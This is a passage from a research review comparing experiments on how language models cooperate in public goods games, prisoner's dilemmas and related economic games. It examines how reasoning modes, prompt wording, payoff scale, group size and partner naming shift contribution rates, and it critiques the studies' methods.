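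Two details of the procedure could also have affected the results. Whenever GPT-4o wrote the wrong number of steps, Li and Shirado asked again until the number was right, so the results leave out trials in which the model finished early. They always listed contributing as Option A, so a model that tends to pick the first option when it answers quickly would contribute less after thinking, even if its generosity hadn't changed. That probably isn't the main cause for GPT-4o, because in another of their games, where Option A meant paying to punish a partner who had given nothing, it chose that option in only 13 of 100 trials.

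The idea for the experiment comes from research on people, including a 2012 study in which players who decided quickly in a public goods game contributed more than those who took longer. This suggested that people give intuitively and hold back when they reflect. Li and Shirado describe that interpretation as still debated, and later human experiments have given mixed results. The fall in GPT-4o's contributions may therefore resemble a human pattern that is uncertain.

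### Five pairs of models

Li and Shirado next compared five pairs of commercial and open models with and without trained reasoning, again with 100 trials for each game. In two pairs, the same model answers with its reasoning mode off and then on. Each of the other three pairs has two separate models from the same developer. The table gives the result without reasoning first, then the result with reasoning.

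| Pair | Type of comparison | Public goods game, contributions per 100 trials | Prisoner's dilemma, cooperation per 100 trials | Dictator game, share given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | One model, off and on | 99, then 93 | 100, then 96 | 41%, then 32% |
| Qwen3-30B | One model, off and on | 64, then 0 | 100, then 0 | 50%, then 10% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | Two models | 96, then 20 | 95, then 16 | 50%, then 42% |
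| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Thinking | Two models | 100, then 2 | 96, then 3 | 47%, then 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | Two models | 23, then 0 | 3, then 0 | 49%, then 28% |

Contributions were lower with reasoning in every pair, but the size of the drop evidently depends on the model. In the two pairs that compare a model with itself, Qwen3-30B went from contributing in most trials to never contributing, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's contributions fell by six points. The six-point difference is significant in Li and Shirado's test (*p* < 0.05), but an exact test gives about *p* = 0.065. Affonso's cooperation rates for Claude Haiku 4.5 were almost identical with and without extended thinking.

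Even these comparisons do not isolate the effect of thinking. Both modes use the same weights, but the developer trained the model to behave in a particular way in each, so switching modes may change more than the amount of text before the answer.

The falls of 76, 98 and 23 points in the three pairs of separate models include the effects of any other differences between the two models in each pair. Li and Shirado assume that models a developer releases close together have similar training data and design, so reasoning would be the main difference. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and o1 in December. Affonso's results give some reason to doubt the assumption, since the cooperation rates of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, both large models from the same developer and series, differed by 25 points.

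DeepSeek-V3 complicates the contrast between reasoning and non-reasoning models. It has no reasoning mode, yet it contributed in only 23 of 100 public goods trials and cooperated in 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas, so a model evidently does not need a long chain of thought to keep its points in a social dilemma. In the dictator game, however, it gave away almost half of its points.

### Groups that mix GPT-4o and o1

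To see whether free-riding is still advantageous over several rounds, Li and Shirado tested every possible mix of GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four. Each mix played 100 games of ten rounds. Every player received 100 new points each round and could see everyone's earlier choices and earnings.

Groups made up only of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups made up only of o1 earned 740. These figures must be gains above the endowments, because four players who never contributed would hold 4,000 points after ten rounds. Each contribution adds 100 points to the group's total, so the GPT-4o groups contributed in about 39 of their 40 decisions and the o1 groups in about 7.

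The first-round contribution rates, about 95% for GPT-4o and 20% for o1, show why o1 looks better inside a mixed group:

| Group | Expected first-round payoff of a GPT-4o player | Expected first-round payoff of an o1 player |
|---|---|---|
| Four GPT-4o | 195 | |
| Two of each | 120 | 195 |
| Four o1 | | 120 |

In the evenly mixed groups, o1 initially earned as much as GPT-4o did among its own copies, and GPT-4o earned as little as o1 did among its own. o1's advantage then shrank. GPT-4o contributed less and less when it played with o1, and the decline was steeper in groups with more copies of o1. o1 contributed somewhat more when it played with GPT-4o. The contribution rate in the evenly mixed groups fell from 57.5% at the start and settled below 50%. If the two models contributed equally often at that point, each earned less than 150 points a round.

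GPT-4o's decline looks like that of a human conditional cooperator in a group with free-riders. The rise in o1's contributions suggests that it wasn't committed to the dominant strategy, because a player who was would not respond to generous partners. In their earlier preprint, Li and Shirado also report that o1 contributed more when its endowment was larger, and conclude that reasoning models don't behave like unconditional defectors.

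### Contributions at rising reasoning effort

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let models contribute any number of tokens and gave them a way to enforce contributions. Seven copies of a model play 15 rounds, and each copy gets 20 new tokens every round. At the start of a round, each copy joins one of two groups, and its contribution goes into that group's pool. The researchers multiply the pool by 1.6 and share it equally among the group's members.

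In one of the groups, members can then reward or punish each other from a separate allowance of 20 tokens, and they keep whatever they do not spend. Each token spent on a reward adds one token to the target's earnings, and each token spent on punishment removes three. Each copy sees the last five rounds, including its own earlier reasons and everyone's choices under labels that change every round.

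As in Li and Shirado's game, the models received no goal. But the researchers told every model to "reason deeply" when choosing a group and to give a brief reason for its contribution. The fine-tuned models therefore also wrote reasons before they acted, so the study compares models with and without special training to reason, rather than reasoning with no reasoning.

| Model | Mean contribution, out of 20 | Choices to join the sanctioning group | Contributions of 5 tokens or fewer | Average payoff per round | Runs |
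|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 99.6% | 0% | 46.8 | 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.88 | 58.9% | 0% | 41.4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 98.5% | 0% | 45.7 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 97.5% | 0% | 48.1 | 5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.57 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 37.0 | 1 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.07 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 | 5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.28 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 43.7 | 5 |
| o1-preview | 9.24 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 43.5 | 1 |
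| o1-mini | 5.39 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 39.8 | 5 |

The four fine-tuned models contributed 77% of the endowment on average, and the reasoning models contributed 48%. No reasoning model gave more than any fine-tuned one. The researchers adapted their design from a 2006 experiment in which human participants gave 18.3 tokens, about as much as Llama-3.3-70B.

Within o3-mini, however, contributions rose with reasoning effort. OpenAI lets users set the effort to low, medium or high, and the model's mean contributions at these settings were 9.28, 11.07 and 12.57 tokens. This is the study's best controlled comparison, since the model stays the same, and its result is the opposite of that from comparing types of model. At high effort, o3-mini's mean contribution was within about one token of GPT-4o's.

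The mean contribution rose with effort, but the pattern of contributions also changed. At low and medium effort, the copies gave about half of their endowment round after round, regardless of the results. At high effort, 69 of the 105 contributions were 15 tokens or more, 31 were 5 or fewer, and only five fell in between, so few were close to the mean of 12.57. Contributions also moved between high and low over the rounds, which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues classify as unstable cooperation.

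As reasoning effort rose from low to high, o3-mini's average payoff fell from 43.7 to 37.0 tokens per round. If nobody punishes, the average payoff should be 40 + 0.6 × the mean contribution, because each contributed token adds 0.6 to the total and rewards only move tokens around. GPT-4o's average payoff was 48.1, almost exactly the 48.2 expected from this formula. For o3-mini at high effort, the expected payoff is 47.5, about 10.5 more than the copies earned. Each punishment destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target, so the copies must have handed out about 2.6 punishments each per round. The same calculation gives losses from punishment of about 5 tokens at medium effort and 2 at low effort. At high effort, o3-mini's group earned less than the 40 tokens each member would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

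Higher effort may therefore have raised contributions partly by increasing the threat of punishment. Fehr and Gächter's human experiments showed that a selfish player can do better by contributing in a group that punishes. If so, the rise is poor evidence that longer reasoning makes o3-mini more generous, and it does not contradict Li and Shirado, whose game had no sanctions.

The high-effort result also comes from a single run, as does the result for o1-preview, which cost about $55 a game. The 105 decisions in a run amount to one independent observation, and a second run might have settled into steady cooperation or collapsed. The rise from low to medium effort is better supported, with five runs at each setting, but it is less than two tokens.

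### How the return depends on who joins

In most public goods games, the MPCR stays the same throughout. In this one it depends on how many players choose the same group, because the researchers divide each multiplied pool by the number of members:

| Members in the group | Return to the contributor for each token |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.60 |

A player alone in a group gets back 1.6 tokens for each one contributed, so even a selfish player should contribute everything. In a group of two, a player loses only 0.2 tokens for each one contributed. The models apparently had to guess which case applied, since they could see who had joined each group in earlier rounds but not in the current one.

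Llama-3.3-70B gave more than o1-mini even though its copies usually faced a lower return, so the varying return does not explain the gap. When all seven copies join one group, each faces a return of 0.23. When they split into two groups, the returns within each group add up to 1.6, so the average across the seven players is 3.2/7, or 0.46, however they divide. Llama's copies were almost always together and gave 18.71 tokens. The copies of o1-mini were usually split, faced about twice the return on average, and gave 5.39.

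But the models also differed in their exposure to sanctions. Copies of o1-mini chose the sanctioning group in only 28% of cases, so they usually decided how much to give where nobody could punish or reward them. Each copy of Llama decided in a group with six others who could do both. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues treat the choice of group as part of a model's cooperative behaviour, which is reasonable, but their averages therefore don't measure willingness to contribute under equal conditions. Comparing the models inside the same group, with the same number of members, would come closer to measuring that.

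### Recent models that defect either way

In *CoopEval* (2026), by contrast, the newer models defect whether or not they reason. The benchmark covers Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o, and a 30B version of Qwen3 without a reasoning mode. In its public goods game, three players each have one point to contribute or keep, and the pool is multiplied by 1.5, for an MPCR of 0.5. Each model gives a percentage chance for each action, and a program then draws the action, so a model can give a graded answer even though the choice is binary.

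In the one-shot public goods game, GPT-4o, the only older model, kept its point about 80% of the time, and the other five models almost always kept theirs. With contribution rate *p*, the average payoff is 1 + 0.5*p*, so the reported average of 1.017 implies a contribution rate of 3.4% across all six models. GPT-4o's 20% would account for almost all of that.

If this result holds in general, the contrast that Li and Shirado, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, found between reasoning models and other models applies only to models from a particular period. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.0 Flash contributed in all 100 of Li and Shirado's trials, while Gemini 3 Flash almost never contributed in *CoopEval*. But *CoopEval* also differs from the earlier studies in its instructions, which tell every model to maximise its own total points. A model that contributes nothing in a one-shot game is therefore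 following its instructions.

The study also offers less evidence about the effect of reasoning than it appears to, because it tests only Gemini 3 Flash both with and without written reasoning. The non-reasoning Gemini 3 Flash answered directly, but the researchers asked every other model, including Qwen3 and GPT-4o, to think step by step.

GPT-4o appears in all three studies, which makes it a useful link between them, although the studies did not all use the same release of the model:

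| Study | Goal given | Reasoning before the answer | Game | GPT-4o's contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Shirado | None | None | One-shot | 96% of trials |
| Li and Shirado | None | 15 steps | One-shot | 33% of trials |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | None | A brief reason | 15 rounds, optional sanctions | 69% of the endowment |
| *CoopEval* | Maximise own points | Step by step | One-shot | About 20% of decisions |

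These rates run from 20% to 96%, a range as wide as most of the gaps between models. Some of the difference between *CoopEval* and the 2025 studies must therefore come from the prompt. Measuring how much would require giving the newer models a prompt with no goal, or telling GPT-4o to maximise its points and having it answer directly. Bin Tareaf's SILICA suite also includes a step-by-step condition, with a different set of models.

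The benchmark paper speculates that developers now train all their models on reasoning traces, which are chains of thought written earlier by other models. A model could then learn the conclusions that such reasoning tends to reach and give them without writing out any reasoning. The paper does not test this. It would explain why switching off reasoning in Gemini 3 Flash made no difference, but the instruction to maximise points explains that equally well.

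### A game with delayed returns

*The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* extends the argument to much smaller models, using a game in which the pool pays nothing at first. Qwen2.5-7B free-rides in this game, and the paper describes it as the model with high reasoning capability. It describes Llama3-8B as relying on instruction-following and intuition.

The study is weak evidence about reasoning. Neither of the two model families it compares is a reasoning model in the usual sense, and different developers trained them on different data. The families also diverged in Bin Tareaf's ordinary public goods game, so the difference may have little to do with delayed returns or reasoning ability. To test the claim, researchers would need to vary reasoning within one model.

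The delay also changes a selfish player's best strategy. If the group is close to the point where the pool starts to pay, a contribution that takes it past that point may earn back more than it costs. Free-riding is then not clearly the best choice, and a model that reasoned well might contribute for selfish reasons.

In the same study, players cooperated more, and more steadily, when they exchanged specific numerical commitments that the others could check. Vague slogans helped only a little. Groups that mixed different models were also more likely to escape deadlock. Both results suggest that Qwen2.5-7B's groups stagnated at least partly because the players could not rely on each other to keep contributing, a problem that better reasoning about one's own payoff cannot solve.

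### Does reasoning lead to the dominant strategy?

The usual explanation is that a model that answers immediately gives the response fine-tuning made most natural, which is often the generous one. A model that works through the payoffs finds that keeping its money pays more whatever the others do, so it keeps it. This does not settle whether contributing nothing counts as skill. The explanation is a causal claim, so the evidence has to show that this reasoning produces the low contributions.

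Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o sort each reason the models wrote into one or more of 15 categories, and grouped the results by how contributions developed over the game.

| Reason given for a contribution | Models with rising or steadily high contributions | Models with falling contributions, chiefly o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging cooperation | 91.5% | 28.1% |
| Equilibrium or rational self-interest | 3.6% | 35.9% |
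| Free-riding on others | 0.1% | 28.3% |
| Any economic reason | 86.4% | 92.0% |

The second and third rows support the explanation, since the models that ended up giving nothing were far more likely to cite the equilibrium or the benefits of free-riding. But these reasons do not cover all of o1-mini's low contributions. 69% of its contributions were 5 tokens or fewer, while between 36% and 64% of its reasons mentioned the equilibrium or the benefits of free-riding. The second figure is a range because a single text could mention both.

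The last row shows that the cooperative models cited economic reasons almost as often. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, contributed all 20 tokens to "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". In a full group of seven, that contribution costs the player about 15 tokens before any rewards or punishments. Llama's high contributions may be partly due to a mistake about the payoffs, and a model that calculated them correctly would contribute less without being any less prosocial.

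Parts of the classification are unreliable. For the models with falling contributions, the published figures put risk aversion at 20.8% of reasons but the broader category that contains it at only 6.3%, which cannot be right. Several other figures repeat exactly from one group of models to the next, and these have no confidence intervals, unlike the figures in the table above. GPT-4o was also the judge, and some of the reasons it judged were its own.

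A more basic difficulty is that a stated reason need not be the cause of a choice. OpenAI does not show the raw chains of thought of its o-series models, so the researchers could classify only the short justification in each reply. The model wrote this after its hidden reasoning, when it may already have chosen its contribution. A model that has chosen to contribute nothing will naturally mention free-riding, whatever led to that choice. The copies also saw their own earlier reasons in later rounds, so they could repeat a justification from round three in round eight for consistency.

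*CoopEval* reports that GPT-4o did not always choose the dominant action when it recognised one. Sometimes it asked the program to choose at random between the two actions instead, to "stay unpredictable".

Li and Shirado's step-by-step experiment avoids some of these problems because the researchers changed the amount of reasoning and measured the effect on contributions. Writing out steps lowered GPT-4o's contributions with that prompt, but the experiment does not show which part of the steps did so. Reasoning first does not always lower cooperation. In *The Memory Curse*, it lowered Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation in one setting but raised Gemma-3-12B's in another.

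Other results from Li and Shirado are hard to explain if reasoning simply helps models discover the dominant strategy. In the dictator game, giving money away plainly costs the giver, so there is nothing to work out, yet reasoning lowered giving in all five pairs. Something other than arithmetic must have changed, perhaps the goal the model adopted. DeepSeek-R1 never contributed in the public goods game, but in all 100 trials of a different game it gave up 6 points to punish a stranger who had taken points from somebody else, which a purely selfish player in a one-off encounter would not do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still contributed in 93 of 100 trials of the public goods game with extended thinking on, although it very probably worked out the game's simple payoffs.

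A broader version of the explanation fits more of the evidence. It holds that reasoning makes a model better at pursuing whatever goal it takes the task to have, and that in a game with points and no stated purpose, many models take the goal to be maximising their own total. *CoopEval* supports this with games in which cooperating raises a player's own payoff. When players could agree on binding contracts that moved points between them, the same six models earned an average of 1.438 points in the public goods game, about 88% of the possible gain, compared with 3% without contracts. Across the benchmark's rules for supporting cooperation, the most common reasons for cooperating were the model's own payoff and equilibrium play, the same kinds of reason that o1-mini gave for contributing nothing.

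This version also suggests an experiment that could separate the payoff arithmetic that reasoning may add from the goal that the model may supply for itself while reasoning. Researchers could state in the prompt that each point the model contributes lowers its own payoff by half a point and raises the group's by one, then have it answer directly. If contributions fell as far as they do with step-by-step reasoning, the arithmetic would be responsible. If they stayed near 96% for GPT-4o, the goal would be the more likely cause. Researchers could also test the goal's role by asking the model to reason step by step about what is best for the group.

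## Changes of wording, payoff, group and partner

GPT-4o's one-shot contribution rate was 96% in Li and Shirado's study and about 20% in *CoopEval*, but the two set-ups differed in several ways. Finding out which difference mattered requires changing one feature at a time.

### Rewording and changes of content

Bin Tareaf built this kind of test into SILICA. Each variant changes one feature of a shared baseline, which has a plain persona, neutral language, a table of the last five rounds and a temperature of 0.7.

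Some variants present the same information differently. The persona appears as a table or a bulleted list instead of a sentence, the history appears as prose, the players have names instead of letters, or the two actions swap places in the list. Other variants change the content by giving the model a self-interested or prosocial persona, describing the actions as acting fairly and exploiting, shortening the history, changing the group size, or asking for step-by-step reasoning.

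A model given a self-interested persona should contribute less, and a good test should detect this. But moving the persona from a sentence into a table doesn't change the game, so any resulting change in contributions is measurement error.

That error can be large in the public goods game, where Qwen2.5-7B's contributions rose 21 points with the table. Rewording affected trends over time less. Qwen3-32B was the only model whose contributions fell as people's do. That decline persisted under every rewording, but in only half of the settings that tested changes of content.

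Bin Tareaf also gives totals for three games together: the public goods game, the prisoner's dilemma, and a naming game in which 24 copies of a model try to settle on a shared name. Rewording shifted behaviour significantly in 8 of 71 comparisons, and changing the content did so in 56 of 111. These shares, 11% and 50%, somewhat overestimate how often a change matters, because Bin Tareaf left out comparisons in which every run gave the same value, meaning the change had no effect. Still, at least one variant shifted behaviour in 23 of 27 combinations of model and game.

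Rewording affected cooperation most in the prisoner's dilemma. Swapping the positions of the actions lowered cooperation by 58 points in Qwen3-14B and 40 points in Llama-3.1-8B. Among the changes of content, a self-interested persona eliminated cooperation in Gemma-2 and Qwen3-8B, and asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step lowered its cooperation by 99 points. Li and Shirado saw the same collapse in Qwen3-30B when they turned on its reasoning mode.

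### The option to punish

Punishment lowered final contributions in four of Bin Tareaf's nine comparable models. The transcripts suggest one reason, which is that punishment can use up most of the gain from cooperating. For the median model, at least one player bought punishment in 97% of runs, and median spending was 2.5 points per player per round. Each point spent removes three from another player, so this rate of spending destroys 10 points per player per round, while full contribution adds only 12. Players who contributed everything and punished at that rate would earn 22 points each, compared with 20 if nobody contributed or punished.

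Bin Tareaf concludes that the models respond to punishment in the opposite way from people. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because most of the models had little room to contribute more. Without punishment, eight of the eleven ended the game contributing at least 78% of their endowment, while people in Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups ended at 16%. When a group already contributes nearly everything, punishment can do little except reduce earnings and provoke retaliation. Models that free-ride by the last round, as Qwen3-32B does, would give a fairer test of whether punishment can raise contributions.

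### One game told as forty stories

Rewording can also replace the whole setting. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, wrote 40 versions of each of seven economic games, mostly with ChatGPT's help. In one version of the public goods game, four members of a laboratory decide how much of their research budgets to put into a shared equipment fund. In another, four colleagues pay into a training budget. The payoffs stay the same across versions, with an endowment between $300 and $2,000 and a multiplier between 1.1 and 2.5. The MPCR therefore lies between about 0.28 and 0.63, so keeping everything is always the dominant strategy.

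The researchers tested whether a model's behaviour in some stories predicts its behaviour in another. For a given story, they fitted two simple rules that predict the contribution from the endowment and the multiplier, one to a set of other stories and one to the story itself. They then tested both rules on decisions from that story that they had left out of the fitting.

To compare the two rules, Dong and colleagues sorted the predictions into up to 20 bins and calculated the total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1. A distance of 0 means the rules produce the same pattern of predictions and choices. A distance of 0.4 means they put at least 40 of every 100 decisions into different bins.

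| Game | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Choice between two lotteries | 0.052 |
| Guessing game and two-by-two games | about 0.2 each |
| Public goods game | 0.464 |
| Ultimatum game (one player offers a split, the other accepts or rejects) | 0.480 |
| Dictator game and trust game | 0.525 each |

Behaviour carried over well in tasks that were mostly arithmetic but badly in those that prompted thoughts about fairness. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the distance in the public goods game by only 0.067. The models did take in the payoff figures, since their reasoning mentioned nearly all of them, but 96% of that reasoning also used the language of fairness.

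The larger model did no better than the smaller one in the only family that allows a comparison. Averaged over all seven games, the distance was 0.308 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.328 for Llama-3.1-70B.

The figure of 0.464 does not mean that contributions moved by 46% of the endowment, because a small change in a prediction can push it into the next bin. Averaged over the games, a rule taken from other stories had a prediction error only about 3% larger than the story's own rule when models answered directly, and 1% larger when they reasoned first. The public goods game was not among the three games with the largest increases. The stories clearly changed what the models did, but these measures don't give the change in dollars.

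It is also debatable whether a new story only rewords the game. Dong et al. treat the story as irrelevant because the payoffs are identical, and argue that a model with the right goals would ignore it. But colleagues in a laboratory will meet again, unlike anonymous participants, and someone who thinks people owe more to their colleagues might want a model to contribute more in the laboratory story. Some of these stories would probably count as changes of content by Bin Tareaf's criterion.

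### Multipliers and languages

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, varied the payoffs by setting the multiplier at 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9. Three copies of a model play ten rounds and know that there are ten. In each round, each copy either contributes 10 points or keeps them.

| Multiplier | MPCR | Cost of contributing 10 points | Gain to the other two players together |
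|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.37 | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| 2.0 | 0.67 | 3.3 | 13.3 |
| 2.9 | 0.97 | 0.3 | 19.3 |

At the highest multiplier, a player gives up a third of a point to give the others more than 19, so a model that put even slight weight on the others' payoffs would contribute. All three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, contributed more as the multiplier rose, as people do in repeated games and several fine-tuned models did in *Coopshift*. Their contributions also fell towards the end of the game, unlike those of most SILICA models. One likely reason is that Huynh and colleagues announced the last round in advance, which makes backward induction possible.

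The researchers ran every condition in English and in Vietnamese. Contributions began at roughly 40 to 60% across conditions, but in Vietnamese they dropped more steeply in the early rounds and ended lower. The averages come from only six games per condition for GPT-4o, eight for Claude and ten for Mistral, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Persona instructions had a stronger effect than language. Copies with a selfish persona contributed in 0 to 2% of decisions in both languages. With a cooperative persona, GPT-4o contributed far more in English than in Vietnamese, while Mistral Large behaved almost the same in both languages.

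Translations seldom change only the wording of a prompt. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, used a related set of prompts for the prisoner's dilemma in five languages. The Arabic and Chinese versions list the payoffs as penalties and then tell the player to maximise its reward, so a model that follows the instructions literally is playing a different game. The English and Vietnamese versions do not have this fault, but an apparent effect of language can easily be an effect of different instructions.

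### The units of payment

Han and colleagues mainly studied the effect of multiplying every payoff in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma by the same constant, which ranged from 0.01 to 1,000. Like restating prices in cents instead of dollars, this should make no difference, since no player's best choice depends on the units. Each of five commercial models played copies of itself, for 10,000 games in total.

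| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

For every model, the difference between lowest and highest is larger than chance would produce. The biggest departures came near the low end, where the payoffs are decimal fractions. At the two smallest scales, where no payoff exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more with a selfish persona than with a cooperative one, the reverse of what Huynh and colleagues saw in the public goods game. Han and colleagues can't say whether the cause is the size of the numbers or the way they are written.

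A prisoner's dilemma result may not carry over to the public goods game, but Li and Shirado found that o1 contributed more when its endowment was larger. Endowments in studies of language models range from 1 unit in *Coopshift* to $2,000 in the stories by Dong and colleagues. Reporting contributions as a fraction of the endowment makes these results look comparable, but it does not remove any effect of the numbers in the prompt.

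### Group size

*AI Defect in Low Payoff Multi-Agent Scenarios* (Kran, 2023) reports an early test of group size from an October 2023 hackathon. It put 2 to 10 copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in a ten-round game with 10 tokens each and multipliers of 1, 1.3, 1.7 and 2. In the fitted model, each additional player raised contributions by 0.22 tokens for GPT-3.5 and 0.53 for GPT-4, so going from two players to ten would add about 1.8 and 4.2 tokens.

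That is surprising, because Kran kept the multiplier fixed as the group grew, so the MPCR fell. With a multiplier of 2, it drops from 1.0 in a group of two to 0.2 in a group of ten. In Isaac and Walker's human experiments, larger groups contributed less when the MPCR fell, but the models seemed to contribute more.

Two details of the study could provide more mundane explanations for the group-size effects. The fitted model has a single baseline for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so if GPT-4 contributed more at every group size, the fit would attribute part of that difference to its response to group size. Also, after the first round, each model saw only the total contributed in the previous round. If every player gives 5 tokens, that total is 10 for two players and 50 for ten, so a model could raise its contribution just because it sees a larger number. Showing the average instead would have avoided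 this.

Some of the conditions were also not dilemmas. With a multiplier of 1, contributing earns the group nothing, and with a multiplier of 2 and two players, a contributor gets back exactly what they put in. GPT-4 responded sensibly to these differences, lowering its contributions by 0.31 tokens per round at a multiplier of 1 and raising them by 0.13 per round at a multiplier of 2. GPT-3.5's contributions fell by about 0.1 per round at both.

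None of these studies separates the effect of group size from that of the MPCR, as Isaac and Walker did for people. That would require testing the same model in groups of, say, 4 and 40, and raising the multiplier in proportion to keep the MPCR constant.

### Models playing against their own name

Copies of one model may have a reason to contribute that strangers lack. If two copies always decide alike, each can expect the other to contribute whenever it does. In *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), two players each receive 10 points a round for 20 rounds, with an MPCR of 0.8. Each earns 16 points a round if both contribute everything and 10 if neither contributes anything, so a player that expects its partner to make the same choice should contribute everything.

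The researchers paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3-235B. They told each model either that it faced "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it faced itself. They also told each player to put collective welfare first, told it to put its own payoff first, or gave it no instruction about goals. They ran 100 games for each combination. The table shows the change in average contribution, in points out of 10, when the prompt gave the model's own name instead of "another AI agent".

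| Model | Both collective | No goal | Both selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, original prompts | −2.3 | +0.5 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, original prompts | −0.4 | +0.5 | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, original prompts | −1.1 | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, original prompts | −2.8 | +0.1 | +2.6 |
| GPT-4o, revised prompts | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, revised prompts | −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
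| Llama 4 Maverick, revised prompts | +0.4 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, revised prompts | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

With the original prompts, models told to be selfish gave more when they believed they were playing a copy of themselves, as the mirroring argument predicts, while models told to be collective gave less. Long and Teplica suggest that the collective models became wary of a partner as capable as themselves. The largest shift was 4.2 points, for a selfish Qwen3-235B whose partner had the collective prompt.

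The revised prompts shrank nearly all of these effects and reversed some. However, Long and Teplica had reworded the instructions, stopped asking for reasoning, and stopped repeating the rules and the partner's name every round, all at the same time. The repetition may have mattered, because Claude Sonnet 4's output sometimes mentioned it and in one game included a complaint about a "SEVENTH reminder". Such remarks appeared in only a few dozen of the 18,000 rounds, so they are weak evidence at most.

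In a third experiment, the models actually played copies of themselves, in groups of four. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 prompted to act collectively gave up to 2.5 points more when they knew they were playing themselves, whereas the same model had given slightly less in the two-player games. GPT-4o showed no significant effect. Long and Teplica found significant differences in 7 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. Naming the partner can evidently change contributions, but not in a consistent direction.

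### Models told how similar their partners are

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave each model a number instead of its partner's name. They told it that its partner's decision-making was some percentage similar to its own, from 0 to 100%, and that every player was trying to maximise its own points. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, six of nine models never cooperated at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level.

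The public goods game was the hardest of the five games tested. It has three players with one point each and a marginal per-capita return of 0.5. Only Gemini 3 Flash contributed at high rates, from 60% similarity upwards. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 never exceeded 42%, and Gemma reached its highest rate only at 100% similarity. Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped cooperating altogether.

The payoffs alone do not explain this drop. Suppose that each of the other two players matches a contribution with probability *b* and otherwise keeps its point. Contributing then has an expected payoff of 0.5 × (1 + 2*b*), or 0.5 + *b*, while keeping the point gives 1 if the others keep theirs too. Contributing is better when *b* is above one half, which is also the threshold in their prisoner's dilemma. Above that threshold, the gain from cooperating is smaller in the public goods game. At 100% similarity, cooperation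 raises a player's payoff by half, whereas it doubles the payoff in the prisoner's dilemma. Kundu and colleagues point out that at 50% similarity both partners match only a quarter of the time, but the expected payoff depends on the average number of contributors, so a model that reasons from the 25% figure alone underestimates the payoff from contributing.

The same researchers also tested the effect of rewording alone, in the prisoner's dilemma. They replaced "similar" with "different" or "dissimilar" and inverted each score, so that 90% similar became 10% different. Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini hardly changed their behaviour. Gemma now cooperated only at a difference of zero, and Claude defected throughout.

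The source of the similarity score affected cooperation less than it should have. When Kundu and colleagues told the models that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, Gemini and Claude still cooperated at high scores. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly identified such a score as noise, but when it reached 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated in about 25% of cases and Gemma in about 67%. Cooperation seems to depend partly on the word "similar" itself, even when it carries no information about what the partner will do.

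### Shifts compared with gaps between sizes

These effects can be set beside the gaps between smaller and larger models, using points of endowment in the public goods game:

| Comparison | Model | Difference in contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 14B model instead of 7B, first round | Qwen2.5 | +17 |
| 32B model instead of 4B, first round | Qwen3 | −85 |
| Persona as a table instead of a sentence | Qwen2.5-7B | +21 |
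| Partner has the model's own name, original prompts | Qwen3-235B | −34 to +42, depending on both players' goals |
| Partner has the model's own name, revised prompts | Qwen3-235B | −6 to +2 |
| Ten players instead of two, fitted | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | +18, +42 |

The table persona shifted Qwen2.5-7B's contribution by 21 points, more than the 17-point gap between it and the 14B model in the first round. A 21-point rise in that round would take the 7B model from 40 to 61% of the endowment, above the 14B model's baseline of 57%. In the tenth round, the same rise would take it from 48 to 69%, still below the 14B model's 79%. Which of the two models contributes more could therefore depend on the layout of one sentence and on which round a researcher reports.

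Models shift by different amounts and in different directions, which can change their ranking. In the prisoner's dilemma run by Han and colleagues, Grok had both the lowest cooperation rate of the five models, 27%, and the highest, 91%, across payoff scales. It therefore ranked last at one scale and first at another, although the game is mathematically the same. An average over all the scales would place it somewhere in between, which matches neither result.

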